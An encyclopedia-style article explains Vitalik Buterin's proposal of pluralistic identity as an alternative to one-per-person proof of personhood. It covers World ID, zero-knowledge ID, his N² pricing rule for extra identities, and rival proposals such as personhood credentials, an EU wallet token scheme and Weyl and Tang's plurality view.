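# Pluralistic identity: Vitalik Buterin's alternative to a single proof of personhood

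## Proof of personhood and Buterin's view of it in 2023

Pluralistic identity is Vitalik Buterin's proposal for how people can show online that they are real and not running many fake accounts. Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, wants people to draw on many overlapping sources of evidence (government documents, platform accounts, body scans, the word of people who know them), so that no single ID issuer becomes the one everybody has to use. He defined the term in a post of 28 June 2025, *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* Much of the reasoning comes from his post of 24 July 2023, *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* He wrote the earlier post in response to Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give each of them exactly one digital identity.

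### Why fake people are a problem

On a forum that ranks posts by votes, one person with a hundred accounts can cast a hundred votes and control the ranking. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) is the classic paper on the problem.

John Douceur, of Microsoft Research, considered a network in which each computer knows the others only through the messages they send. He proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, only an attacker's limited resources restrict how many participants it can pose as. The network can require every participant to solve a computational puzzle at the same moment, but an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can still pass for ρ participants. If the puzzles arrive one after another, even that limit disappears,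 because the attacker can use the same machine to solve each in turn.

When humans ran fake accounts, the scarce resource was labor, because making a thousand accounts talk like a thousand different people took a staff. The accounts cost very little. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), paying to get past the text-message check at sign-up cost an average of $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK over the year to July 2025, or about $260 for a thousand American accounts.

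Language models can now do much of that work. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once and then pick the human. The judges picked GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar test in Finnish. The final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, although the researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance.

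A short chat with a stranger is an easier test for an AI to pass than a year of posting among people who remember what it said. But Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that one adversary could operate thousands of AI personas that keep their own memories, vary their tone and adapt to replies. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms of this kind are in wide use.

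Cruder versions already do damage. Singh (2026), in *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*, reported that the relaunched link-sharing site Digg was laying off staff after AI agents and automated accounts had undermined its voting. Digg had also failed to win users from established rivals, so bots were not the only cause. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines public registries where AI agents collect reviews. On the blockchain Base, the analysis flagged 92.6% of the reviews that came with a claimed proof of payment as Sybil activity, nearly the same rate as for reviews with no evidence.

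### What proof of personhood asks for

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, ideally without revealing who that person is. Buterin's simplest version in 2023 was a list of public keys. A public key is the half of a cryptographic key pair that its owner can publish, and the owner uses the secret private half to prove control of it. Each human can add only one key to the list, and bots can't add any.

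In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) credit the term "proof of personhood" to a 2017 paper by Borge and colleagues. They require that no two people share an identifier and that no person hold more than one. They also describe a trilemma between resisting Sybil attacks, letting anyone create an identity without a central third party, and keeping personal information private. The projects they reviewed met these three goals only to different degrees.

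Buterin thought proof of personhood was worth pursuing despite its difficulty because the alternatives were worse. Without it, he argued, rich actors and hostile governments can capture any online vote, even the likes on a social media post. Services could charge for access instead, but a price high enough to stop attackers also shuts out many honest users with low incomes. Passports and credit cards solve the problem but greatly reduce privacy, and a government that issues IDs can issue fake ones.

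There are two broad ways to build the list, and both tie an account to something that software cannot simply copy. One uses a person's body, and the other uses social ties, with people vouching for each other. In Buterin's example, if Alice, Bob, Charlie and David are all verified humans and all attest that Emily is human, then she probably is. A system can strengthen this inference by penalizing Alice if Emily turns out to be fake.

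Douceur had already found a flaw in this idea. If a system accepts anyone for whom *q* accepted members vouch, an attacker who gets *q* accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. In Emily's case *q* is four, so four bad accounts would be enough to fill the list with fakes. Douceur's proof assumes that participants are strangers who meet only over a network, but Alice and Emily may know each other. Buterin also pointed out that if only a few real users vouch for fakes, graph theory can put an upper bound on how many fakes get verified. So a vouching system has to analyze the structure of the whole social graph (the network of who knows or vouches for whom), not just count signatures.

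### How World ID works

Worldcoin, which renamed itself World in 2024, chose biometrics. In 2023, Buterin described the sign-up for its identity system, World ID, roughly as follows.

1. The user installs an app, which generates a private key and a public key.
2. The user visits an Orb, a ball-shaped scanner, and looks into its camera while showing it a code that contains the public key.
3. The Orb checks that it is looking at a live human, and that the iris does not match that of anyone who signed up earlier.
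4. If both checks pass, the Orb signs a message approving a hash of the iris scan, and the hash goes into a database. The system keeps the hash and not the full scan.

A hash is a short string that a computer derives from a piece of data. With an ordinary hash, even the smallest change in the data gives a completely different string. Two scans of the same eye are never quite identical, so Worldcoin used an algorithm that gives similar strings for similar scans. If a new user's string is too close to an existing one, they have presumably signed up before.

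The user does not need another iris scan after this. When they later want to show a website that they are a unique human, the app produces a zero-knowledge proof (ZK proof), a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here it proves the statement "I hold the private key to one of the public keys in the database." The website does not learn which public key is the user's. Even someone who scans the user's eye again cannot use the scan to look up what the user has done online.

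Buterin's 2025 post describes the general method, which works just as well for a passport whose chip the user reads with a phone. He calls any ID used with this method "ZK-wrapped". The phone holds a secret value *s*, and a public registry holds its hash, H(*s*), from which nobody can recover *s*. To join an application, the phone computes an ID specific to that application, H(*s*, app_name), and attaches a ZK proof that this ID comes from the same *s* as one of the hashes in the registry.

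The same *s* and application name always give the same ID, so a forum can detect and refuse a user's attempt to open a second account. A different application name gives an unrelated ID, so the forum and a dating site cannot find the same person on both by comparing their lists. World ID adds a session number to the calculation, which can also keep a user's separate actions within one application from being linked.

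### What worried Buterin about it

Buterin saw four major risks in World ID: privacy, accessibility, centralization and security.

Buterin was less worried about privacy than many critics. Anyone who scans your eye, openly or in secret, can compute its iris hash and check the database to see whether you have a World ID. The hash might also reveal some information about sex, ethnicity or medical conditions. Buterin thought this was far less than ordinary street cameras collect, and that storing iris hashes seemed private enough. Proof of Humanity, a rival system that runs on an ordinary phone, publishes a video of every member's face so that others can challenge fakes. For people who wanted more privacy than World ID offered, Buterin suggested multi-party computation, which would split the hash database among several parties who could compute on it jointly without any of them being able to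 read it. *Exploring Proof of Personhood* (Bloemen, 2024), a talk at an Ethereum conference, drew on Buterin's 2023 post to present this technique alongside ZK proofs.

Accessibility was a problem because the world had billions of smartphones but only a few hundred Orbs. EconoTimes reported in *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) that Proof of Human, as World now calls its iris-based check, still required a trip to an Orb in October 2026.

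Buterin was more troubled by centralization. Users cannot see inside an Orb, so even if all the software were open and perfect, whoever builds the hardware could hide a back door in it and create as many fake humans as they liked. ZK proofs would make this worse in one respect, by hiding the fakes among the real users. He proposed audits and a way to hold individual Orbs accountable, so that the system could cut off a bad one. These measures limit the damage only after somebody notices the problem.

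Under security, Buterin listed hacked phones and artificial eyes or heads good enough to fool the scanner. He spent longer on the risk that a real person might hand their ID to someone else, which no scanner can fix.

The simplest case is a sale, in which a buyer pays a passer-by to look into an Orb while holding up the buyer's code, and so gets a valid ID. Buterin expected that many people who had never heard of proof of personhood would do this for $30. His fix was to let anyone register again, which cancels their earlier ID. A bought ID is worth little if the seller can soon cancel it. But this works only once people understand what they have sold and can easily reach an Orb.

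Renting is harder to stop, because the owner keeps the ID and does as the renter asks. This hardly matters for a daily token payment, since the rent would be about the size of the payment, but it matters a great deal for a vote. Some voting systems let people secretly replace an earlier vote, so that a briber can't know whether the vote they paid for still counts, but this defense fails if the briber controlled the key from the moment of registration. Buterin suggested either running the whole application inside a multi-party computation, so that users can't prove to anyone what they did, or having several randomly chosen local people supervise each registration. He noted that social graphs might do better here because they already rely on local people to register newcomers.

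Coercion is another risk. A government could scan its citizens at the border, register them under keys it controls, and ban independent Orbs so that nobody can undo the registration. Buterin did not think any design could prevent this outright, but he hoped to make it conspicuous, for instance by having people speak a set phrase during registration so that they could not be scanned without knowing it.

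He also addressed the broader objection that any ID system, however private its design, will become a surveillance tool once powerful institutions adopt it, so the sensible response is to obstruct all of them. He understood the fear but thought obstruction would lead to a world where one person can always pretend to be ten thousand. In 2023 he still took one ID per person as the starting point and hoped that pseudonyms could be built on top of it. For example, an application could allow five profiles per ID or charge $N² for N accounts.

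### Social graphs, biometrics and the hybrid

Supporters of vouching said it avoided most of these problems, and Buterin largely agreed. A social graph needs no special hardware, collects no biometric data, and avoids the permanent arms race between scanner makers and people who build fake eyes. Someone with two separate online lives could get both verified, but an attacker would find it hard to do the same for a thousand identities, because each one needs real relationships. A graph can also produce a score instead of a scanner's yes or no, so a mistake is less likely to lock a person out altogether.

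Against this he set four weaknesses:

- **Bootstrapping.** To join, you must know someone who is already in. Whole regions can miss out if nobody there joined early.
- **Privacy.** The system learns who knows whom, which can be more dangerous to reveal than an iris hash. ZK proofs help, but hiding the data is harder when the system has to analyze the whole graph.
- **Inequality.** The flexibility that lets an activist keep a second identity also lets a rich, well-connected person collect many.
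- **Collapse into centralization.** Most people won't spend their time telling an app which of their acquaintances are real. The system will drift toward easier ways in, such as government ID, until the graph is just a record of which states recognize which citizens.

The last of these seems the most damaging, because it needs no attacker. It follows from ordinary laziness.

Buterin compared vouching with two kinds of biometrics, one that runs on ordinary phones and laptops, as in Proof of Humanity, and one that needs a special device like the Orb. He rated each approach on four criteria.

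| Approach | Privacy | Ease of joining and growing | Resistance to central control | Keeping out fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social graph | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High, if done well |
| Biometrics on ordinary devices | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Biometrics on special devices | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

These are Buterin's own ratings, not measurements, and the condition "if done well" matters a lot. Social graphs score low on privacy even though they require no eye scans. Early graph projects, including Circles, exposed their members' connections, while the Orb published only hashes. Phone-based biometrics were the easiest to join, but he expected them to fail first, perhaps within one or two years, because AI-generated fakes would make them useless.

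Buterin concluded that none of the three forms of proof of personhood was ideal, so they should work together. His hybrid path starts with biometrics because they can grow fast among people who do not know one another, as India had shown with Aadhaar, its national biometric ID. A social graph that begins with a few hundred friends of its founders would always have to either leave out most of the world or admit communities its members had no way to check. Buterin thought a graph could work if it began with tens of millions of people who already hold biometric IDs. (World ID had passed 10 million users by the time of his 2025 post.) Those people would vouch for others, and the graph would take over more of the verifying as its algorithms improved.

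## Buterin's case for pluralistic identity

In 2023 Buterin started from a limit of one ID per person and hoped people could build pseudonyms on top of it. In 2025, in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, he argued that this limit is itself the main problem, and remains a problem even when the cryptography works perfectly.

### Why ZK-wrapped ID looks like a win

Buterin's argument starts from d/acc, his programme of speeding up defensive technologies that do not concentrate power. He introduced it in *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023, partly as an answer to e/acc ("effective accelerationism"), a movement to speed up technology in general. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin thinks free and loosely governed societies survive best where defense is easy, and his favorite example is mountainous Switzerland. Where attack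 is easy, he thinks people are more likely to end up under whoever is strongest. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he wrote that a technology should shift the balance toward defense without handing more power to central authorities.

ZK-wrapped ID seems to protect votes and forums against bots without requiring people to tell each service who they are. The 2023 essay used a ZK-wrapped passport as an example of d/acc, since the holder can prove they are a unique citizen of a country without revealing which citizen. The follow-up listed ZK proofs in government ID among the past year's progress.

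It also improves on what services do now. A site may need to know only that a visitor is over 18 or isn't a bot, yet it asks for their full legal identity. This breaks the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the information it needs. Phone numbers and credit cards partly fix this, because the site sees the number and only the phone company or bank knows whose it is, but phone numbers leak all the time.

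Buterin accepts all of this. He thinks the risks are much the same whether the ID comes from an iris scan or a passport, though the trade publication Biometric Update described his post as taking a few jabs at World.

### Three objections to one ID per person

Pseudonymity means acting under a lasting name that nobody can link to your legal identity, and it usually takes more than one account. Some people keep one Instagram account for the public and another for close friends. An ordinary person can easily get about five Google accounts today. But a one-per-person ID lets a service recognize and refuse a second account.

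World ID's session numbers could reduce this problem, but Buterin doesn't expect social media companies to use them. He assumes the companies will give each user one fixed ID, a choice they can defend as convenient for users and that also suits their business and political interests. People would then have less practical pseudonymity than they have now, even if the cryptography holds. This prediction matters only where a service requires the ID. People can still use a pseudonym on a forum that accepts an email address instead.

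His second objection is coercion. The ZK proof hides the links between a person's accounts only while no one else has the secret value on their phone. Anyone who obtains it can compute the person's ID for every application and find all of their activity. A government could demand the secret, and an employer could make full disclosure a condition of the job. Buterin points out that the US had already started requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Someone with ordinary accounts can disclose some and hide others, but a one-per-person system removes that option because the official knows each person has only one account.

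As a partial remedy, Buterin suggests that the user and the service could generate the application-specific ID together, through a multi-party computation, so that the user can't prove which account is theirs unless the service takes part. An official would then need help from every service as well as from the user. However, each application would need an operator online to do its share of the computing, which rules out applications that are just a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain without an operator. Buterin says only that the remedy makes coercion harder, and it would presumably help least against a government that can also put pressure on the service.

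The third objection has nothing to do with privacy. Every kind of ID makes errors:

- Stateless people have no passport, and many other people have not got one yet, while a person with two citizenships can have two.
- Hackers could break into a passport issuer, or a hostile intelligence agency could print millions of fake identities to sway an online vote.
- An injury to the eyes or hands can make a biometric check impossible.
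- Attackers might go beyond artificial eyes and grow real body parts if a biometric ID ever becomes valuable enough.

Buterin argues that these errors do most harm in systems that try to enforce one ID per person. That seems right for fraud, because such a system leads services to treat every ID as a separate person. Exclusion seems to result less from the limit of one ID than from the lack of another way to get one, since a stateless person would still have no ID if every passport yielded five.

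### Why paying is not enough

One could avoid these risks by doing without IDs. Some cypherpunks, who favor cryptography as a defense against governments and companies, would rely entirely on proof of wealth, which limits fake accounts by requiring a payment or deposit for each one.

The idea is older than blockchains. Adam Back's Hashcash made the sender's computer do some work for each email, so sending spam in bulk took a lot of computation. The Ethereum Foundation's *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets* (2015) used Hashcash as a model for what security deposits could do. The forum Something Awful charged $10 for an account, and users lost that money if the moderators banned them.

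A refundable deposit is better than a fee because honest users get their money back, so a service can ask for much more than it could charge. At $20 an account, an honest user ties up $20 for a while, but someone running a million bots has to tie up $20 million and gradually loses it as moderators catch the bots. Proof of wealth also avoids all three of Buterin's objections to one-per-person ID, at least for people who have the money. They can open as many pseudonymous accounts as they can fund, there is no complete list of those accounts for an official to demand, and nobody checks their passport or their eyes.

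Charging for accounts has worked less well in practice. Buterin suspects that the need for a new credit card, rather than the $10 fee, was what deterred banned Something Awful users from returning. Twitter's $8-a-month checkmark was too cheap to stop much abuse, and he says most users now ignore it. A higher price might stop more abuse, but he describes two kinds of use for which no price works.

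Buterin calls the first class "UBI-like", after universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. These schemes aim to give something to as many people as possible whether or not they can pay, so an entry fee would defeat their purpose. Worldcoin, for example, gives small regular amounts of its WLD token to anyone with a World ID. Buterin doesn't expect such tokens to cover anyone's living costs, but he thinks they can give people enough cryptocurrency for a few basic transactions, such as registering a name on Ethereum, setting up a ZK identity or paying for a social media platform. An application could also give each person a few free transactions. A third variant is a "universal basic security deposit", where a service can punish misbehavior by penalizing the user's identity, so the user doesn't need to put up money.

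The second class is "governance-like" and includes formal votes, likes and retweets. Suppose votes are for sale at a flat price and user A has ten times the resources of user B. A can buy ten times as many votes and also has ten times as much to gain or lose from the result, so each vote is worth ten times as much to A as it is to B. A's votes therefore bring A 100 times the benefit that B gets from voting, which gives A far more reason to vote, study the options and manipulate the system. Buterin uses this to explain why the largest holders have outsized influence when each coin counts as one vote.

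His other argument is that the views of a thousand people with $100 each probably contain more knowledge than the view of one person with $100,000, and their biases partly cancel out. A voting system that counts only dollars can't distinguish the two cases. Buterin extends this argument to "informal voting", by which he means people shaping a culture through what they say in public.

Neither UBI-like schemes nor governance-like systems strictly need one ID per person. A UBI-like scheme needs the first ID to be free and further ones to become too expensive to be worth collecting. A governance-like system needs some indication of whether it is dealing with one actor or many people acting separately.

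Buterin still builds on deposits where he thinks they are enough. In February 2026, Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, proposed a way to pay for AI models anonymously. (Davide Crapis leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation.) In their example, a user deposits 100 USDC, a token worth about $100, and makes 500 requests that the provider can't link to the depositor or to each other. Each request uses up a numbered ticket. If *C* is the most that one request can cost, *D* the deposit and *R* the refunds so far, the user must prove in zero knowledge that

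(*i* + 1) · *C* ≤ *D* + *R*

before using ticket number *i*, where the numbering starts at zero.

To prevent a user from spending one ticket twice, each request must include a point on a straight line, *y* = *k* + *a* · *x*, where *k* is the user's secret key, *a* depends on the key and the ticket number, and *x* is a hash of the message. One point reveals nothing useful about *k*. Two different messages on the same ticket give two points on the same line, which are enough to calculate *k*, and whoever does so can take the deposit. The user also puts up a second stake, which the provider can destroy but not keep if a request breaks the provider's rules, for example by asking for help building a weapon. The provider therefore has no financial reason to invent violations. A commenter on *ZK API Usage Credits* pointed out a weakness in this scheme, which is that the deposit is a public transaction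 and so shows that its owner uses the service.

In July 2026 Buterin released a demo of an anonymous message board. According to The Block's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin 'vibe-codes' anonymous billboard demo with onchain moderation* (2026), a user who deposits 0.001 ETH, Ethereum's currency, can post once an hour, and one who deposits 0.01 ETH can post ten times an hour. A language model checks posts against a published policy. If it flags a post, the user has to wait longer before posting again.

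A deposit seems to be enough for AI access. Someone who makes ten times as many requests pays for ten times as much computing and gains no power over other users. Buterin wants a different mechanism for collective decisions. Crypto News Navigator's *Vitalik Backs Anonymous Voting for Ethereum* quotes a post of 2 February 2026 in which he called for a "non-financialized preference-setting gadget" in blockchain governance. It is less clear whether a deposit is enough for the message board. The board's posting limit rises in direct proportion to the deposit, and Buterin gives public speech as an example of informal voting, so by his 2025 reasoning he should worry about rich users there. But the board is a toy, and he may have picked the easiest rule to code.

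### The N² rule

Buterin wants it to be as easy as possible to get several identities, as long as large actors can't dominate votes or drain handouts. Ideally, he thinks, *N* identities should cost *N*². If an actor with *N* times the resources gets *N* times the votes and values each one *N* times as much, its total benefit grows as *N*². Under this pricing, an actor with ten times the resources pays 100 times as much for 100 times the benefit, so it gets the same return as a small actor.

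With a base price of $1, the two rules compare as follows.

| Identities | Total cost, linear rule | Total cost, N² rule | Cost of the last one under N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| 5 | $5 | $25 | $9 |
| 10 | $10 | $100 | $19 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999 |

The last column is the difference between two neighboring squares, *N*² − (*N* − 1)² = 2*N* − 1. For the thousandth identity that is $1,000,000 − $998,001 = $1,999. A person who wants a main account and two pseudonyms pays $9 in total. The rule favors a real crowd over a single actor with the same number of accounts. A thousand separate people pay $1,000 in total for one identity each, while one person posing as a thousand pays $1,000,000.

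Buterin says the rule also suits UBI-like uses. It limits how many identities a cheater can profitably buy. If each identity brings in a $20 handout, the tenth is still worth buying at $19, but the eleventh costs $21. The first identity would have to be free, so a real scheme would waive the first dollar or require some effort instead.

The derivation assumes that an actor's stake in the outcome grows in proportion to their resources. This is plausible for investors voting on a company they own, but less so for a small, fanatical group or a foreign government that cares far more about an election than its budget for fake accounts would suggest. The square is therefore better read as a reasonable compromise than as an exact price. It is also unclear whether anyone can charge it without knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Builders have not yet implemented it. *Resilient Plural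 Identity*, from the Ethereum privacy team IPTF, cites Buterin's rule, but the prototype it describes requires a refundable 0.1 ETH per identity, so ten identities cost only ten times as much as one.

A simpler compromise would be to allow everyone a fixed number of identities. Buterin suggested five profiles per ID in 2023, but he now rejects this because an official who knows that everyone has five can demand all five. If each extra identity is gradually harder to get, officials have no fixed number to demand. He also wants people to have spare identities, so that one slip doesn't lose them their only pseudonym. Pseudonyms are easy to expose because it takes only 33 bits of information to single out one person in the world (2³³ is about 8.6 billion), and AI tools can collect those bits from clues such as word choice and posting times.

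### Explicit and implicit forms

Buterin thinks pluralistic identity, in which no issuer is dominant, can come close to a system where *N* identities cost *N*². No office exists to charge that price, and he doesn't propose one. Pluralistic identity has two forms.

In explicit pluralistic identity, people prove who they are through attestations, which are signed statements from other community members, who are verified the same way. This is the social-graph approach from Buterin's 2023 post, and Circles is an example already in operation. The paper *Decentralized Society*, which Buterin co-wrote, describes such designs in more detail.

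In such a system, people can build a reputation for a pseudonym through what they do under it. They can also give it some initial credibility from their main identity by using a ZK proof to show, for example, that they own a certain amount of cryptocurrency or have a certain kind of follower on Twitter. Buterin also imagines replacing separate identities with a cloud of provable past actions, from which a person would show whichever part a situation required.

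Each extra identity needs its own relationships and history, so a second is feasible but a thousandth is very hard. However, Buterin does not argue in the post that the difficulty grows as *N*², and he had warned in 2023 that well-connected people could collect many identities.

Implicit pluralistic identity is roughly what exists today. Google, Twitter, similar companies in other countries and many governments all issue some form of ID, and most services accept several because they would otherwise lose users. Most people have some of these IDs and few have all of them. They get the easy ones first, and each additional one takes more effort for less benefit. Buterin writes that the resulting cost curve is steeper than quadratic but still has most of the right properties, though he offers no measurements. His claim is plausible for a person who collects IDs one by one and soon runs out of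 providers. It applies less well to a criminal who buys Google accounts by the thousand, since the next account may cost no more than the last.

Services can also combine several kinds of evidence. If a service instead accepts any one of ten IDs, it is only as strict as the weakest of them. IPTF gives the example of Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, which adds up weak signals into a single score. Organizers of grant rounds have used it to keep out fake voters.

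Both forms address the three objections better than a single ID does. People can keep pseudonyms, and a government that demands "all your IDs" can't tell whether it has received them all. Errors also do less damage, because someone whose eyes a scanner can't read probably has a passport, and a stateless person probably has some other way to show that they are real. Buterin himself hedges with "probably", and the people who have no alternative are likely to be those with the fewest documents and connections.

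These benefits disappear if any one ID gets close to 100% market share, because services can then realistically demand it as the only way to log in. Buterin considers this the biggest risk from projects that try too hard to be universal. It could happen even if World does nothing sinister, because each new user makes it a little easier for services to drop the alternatives, which gives the remaining people a reason to sign up. A government could produce the same result faster by making its digital ID compulsory.

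Buterin's preferred solution is for the one-per-person projects to merge with social graphs, much as in his earlier hybrid. In 2023 he wanted the merger mainly to improve verification, but now he also wants it to keep a successful ID from becoming the only one. He doesn't say at what market share a project should stop growing, or why a company close to winning the whole market would agree to merge.

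## Two other positions: one identity per person, and identity made of social ties

Buterin wants a second or third identity to be easy to get. People who build one-per-person IDs disagree, because a second identity lets its owner vote twice. The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, object to such IDs for a different reason than Buterin does. They think a body scan or a document contains too little information about a person, and that identity should rest on the many people and institutions who already know that person.

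### The case for exactly one identity

Equal votes and equal payments depend on nobody signing up twice. According to the Worldcoin white paper, reproduced in WorldDAO's *Proof of Personhood (PoP)*, a global basic income and the democratic governance of AI need a highly secure way to prevent multiple registrations. Buterin's N² rule doesn't meet this need, because anyone willing to pay $100 gets ten votes. That may be tolerable for likes on a forum, but few people would accept it in a referendum.

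AI agents have added a second argument for limiting each person to one identity. Nick Pickles of Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that they turn bots from "an irritation to an existential threat" to the internet. World's *Private Proof of Human* (2026) argues that checking that a human is present is no longer enough. Apple's Face ID, for example, doesn't confirm that a user has no other account. Someone running AI agents could hire workers in what World calls "human farms" to pass such checks around the clock, with each worker vouching for thousands of agents. If the check also establishes uniqueness, each worker can vouch for only one account.

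This has a precedent. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that by 2010 people were solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, for as little as a dollar per thousand. Limiting each person to one ID would not stop workers from renting theirs out, but a farm that wanted a million accounts would need a million people.

World rejects government IDs and face recognition as substitutes for its own hardware. It considers government IDs ineffective and a surveillance risk. It says face recognition is too easy to fool and too inaccurate to establish uniqueness for everyone, so it would exclude billions of people.

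World relies on ZK proofs to keep a person's uses of the ID unlinkable. It also argues that proof of personhood reduces surveillance, because a platform that can't tell people from bots has a reason to monitor everybody. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* quotes World's argument that without such proof, influence goes to whoever can afford bots and purchased accounts. The skeptical article says that everything about the project "oozes with a desire to rule the world".

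World does not appear to have replied directly to Buterin's June 2025 post, and this argument doesn't answer it. Limiting bots takes power from the people who run them, but it also gives power to whoever decides who counts as a person.

### One credential from each of several issuers

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a form of proof of personhood that doesn't depend on one company or on biometrics. The 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford, MIT and elsewhere. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that an issuer gives to a real person who hasn't had one from that issuer before. The proposal has two requirements:

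- **Credential limits.** Each issuer gives a person at most one credential and regularly makes holders renew or confirm it, so that a stolen or sold credential doesn't work for long.
- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** Each service sees a separate pseudonym, as with a ZK-wrapped ID, and even services and issuers that pool their records can't use the credential to link them.

The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues reject a system that gives people unlimited credentials, because it wouldn't stop bot farms. They also reject a single issuer that gives everyone one credential, because people who distrust that issuer would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. They prefer several issuers, so that each person can hold a few credentials in total. If a site accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, a person can have three accounts there. A site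 could also allow several unlinked accounts per credential.

This is close to pluralistic identity, ten months before Buterin named the idea. It largely meets his objection about errors, which matters for the roughly 850 million people with no official ID. It also allows a few pseudonyms.

The number of issuers is still a fixed cap, much like the limit of five profiles per ID that Buterin rejected, but an official can't be sure that everyone has a credential from every issuer.

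Services may also have reasons to undo the pluralism. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site worried about duplicates could accept issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each certify only their own residents. They also consider whether issuers should cooperate to find people who hold credentials from more than one. Either step would bring most people back to one identity per site. The proposal allows pluralism but leaves the choice to services, and Buterin expects many to choose the strict option.

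*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) addresses the formal cryptography. Porcelli describes personhood credentials as a concept and framework that have not yet been deployed.

### The Clear Human Web

EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds identification data unique to each person within that state. In a paper last revised on 31 October 2026, Lorenzo Porcelli, an independent researcher, describes how people could use the wallet to show a website that they are human without revealing who they are.

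1. Once per period, or "epoch", the wallet proves to a token issuer that it holds a valid state ID. It discloses no name or other attribute, and gives the issuer a pseudonym.
2. The browser sends the issuer *k* random values in disguised form. The issuer signs them without being able to read them, and the browser removes the disguise. These are the tokens.
3. When a site asks for proof, the browser hands over one token. The site checks the signature, refuses any token it has seen before, and opens a session.

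The state issues the ID, and a separate registered issuer can hand out the tokens, though a state may also run an issuer. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognize them later, even with a site's help. The issuer and the site could still guess whose token it is from network addresses or the timing of a visit.

If a site accepts *m* issuers, and issuer *i* gives each person *kᵢ* tokens per epoch, the number of different visitors *N* that one person can be on that site is limited to

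*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₘ.

Adler and colleagues' example of three accounts is the case of three issuers with *k* = 1.

Users can still exceed the limit. Issuers count tokens per pseudonym, and today's wallets let a user delete a pseudonym and create another, so the same person can get another *k* tokens. Porcelli's ideal is *k* = 1 with wallets that prevent this. Buterin's first objection would then apply again, because a person could no longer appear as two visitors to one site in the same epoch.

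Multiple issuers also add less variety here than in Adler and colleagues' scheme, because they all check the same kind of state ID. Someone without a state ID can't get tokens from any issuer, and a state that revokes a person's ID prevents them from getting their next batch from any issuer.

The design might also lead more sites to require state ID. From 24 December 2026, EU rules will require any service that wants to query a wallet directly to register. Under Porcelli's scheme, only the token issuer has to register. That makes the scheme practical for small sites, but it would also let almost any site easily demand proof of a state ID.

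### How near any ID is to being the only login

Buterin's biggest worry about one-per-person IDs was that one of them would become the only login that services accept. World ID is far from that. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. The worldwide total is about 0.2% of the world's population.

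World has found some well-known partners. In April, Zoom planned to use World ID against deepfakes in video calls, DocuSign was testing it for signatures, and Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the US. The investment firm VanEck was testing an Orb in its office to verify employees. Most of these seem to be extra checks inside services that people can already access in other ways. In June, Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity* reported that Tools for Humanity would start charging applications for verification. The company had also announced layoffs and planned to shrink its presence in most of its markets.

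World no longer relies on iris scans alone. Its protocol now accepts a selfie, a government ID or an Orb scan, and each service decides which level it requires. This seems inconsistent with World's paper from the month before, in which it called government IDs ineffective and said that face checks can be spoofed. The change also complicates Buterin's idea of market share, because if World became the standard app for presenting every kind of evidence, people would still have only one login even though they could prove themselves in several ways.

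Some governments have come much closer to universal enrollment. India's Aadhaar had enrolled more than 99% of the population by the time Weyl and Tang wrote *Identity and Personhood*, a chapter of their book *Plurality*. Each person gave a photo, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises, which the system compared with its records before issuing a number. Enrollment agents were paid to sign up as many people as possible. The government also made Aadhaar a key part of public services, including a monthly ration for over 800 million people.

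Yet India's Supreme Court limited the private sector's use of Aadhaar, and Adler and colleagues note that private services must apply to the government before using it to identify people. The US Social Security number has a similar history. The government created it in the 1930s to run a pension system, but by the 1960s many agencies and companies were asking for it, and lawmakers later restricted its use.

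Enrollment alone does not determine whether an ID becomes compulsory. Aadhaar is well past the point where Buterin would expect private services to drop the alternatives, and the law seems to be part of the reason they have not. His proposal relies on competition among issuers to keep any one ID optional. Courts and legislatures can help with that, but they can also make an ID compulsory, as the ration shows.

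### Weyl and Tang's alternative

Plurality is Weyl and Tang's philosophy of cooperation across social differences, and it gives the connections between people as much weight as the people themselves. Their chapter on identity starts with the problem that an identity system must both establish who someone is and protect that identity from misuse, but the easiest ways of doing the first often undermine the second. For example, a password identifies its owner, but anyone who sees it can impersonate them.

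They think both ways of using biometrics have serious problems. If administrators check fingerprints or irises every time someone needs a service, as in Aadhaar, they can track that person through many parts of life. Activists in India have warned that this could happen to the Muslim minority. Using biometrics only to open an account, as World ID does, protects privacy better, but people could sell their accounts or register with artificial eyes, as Buterin had also warned.

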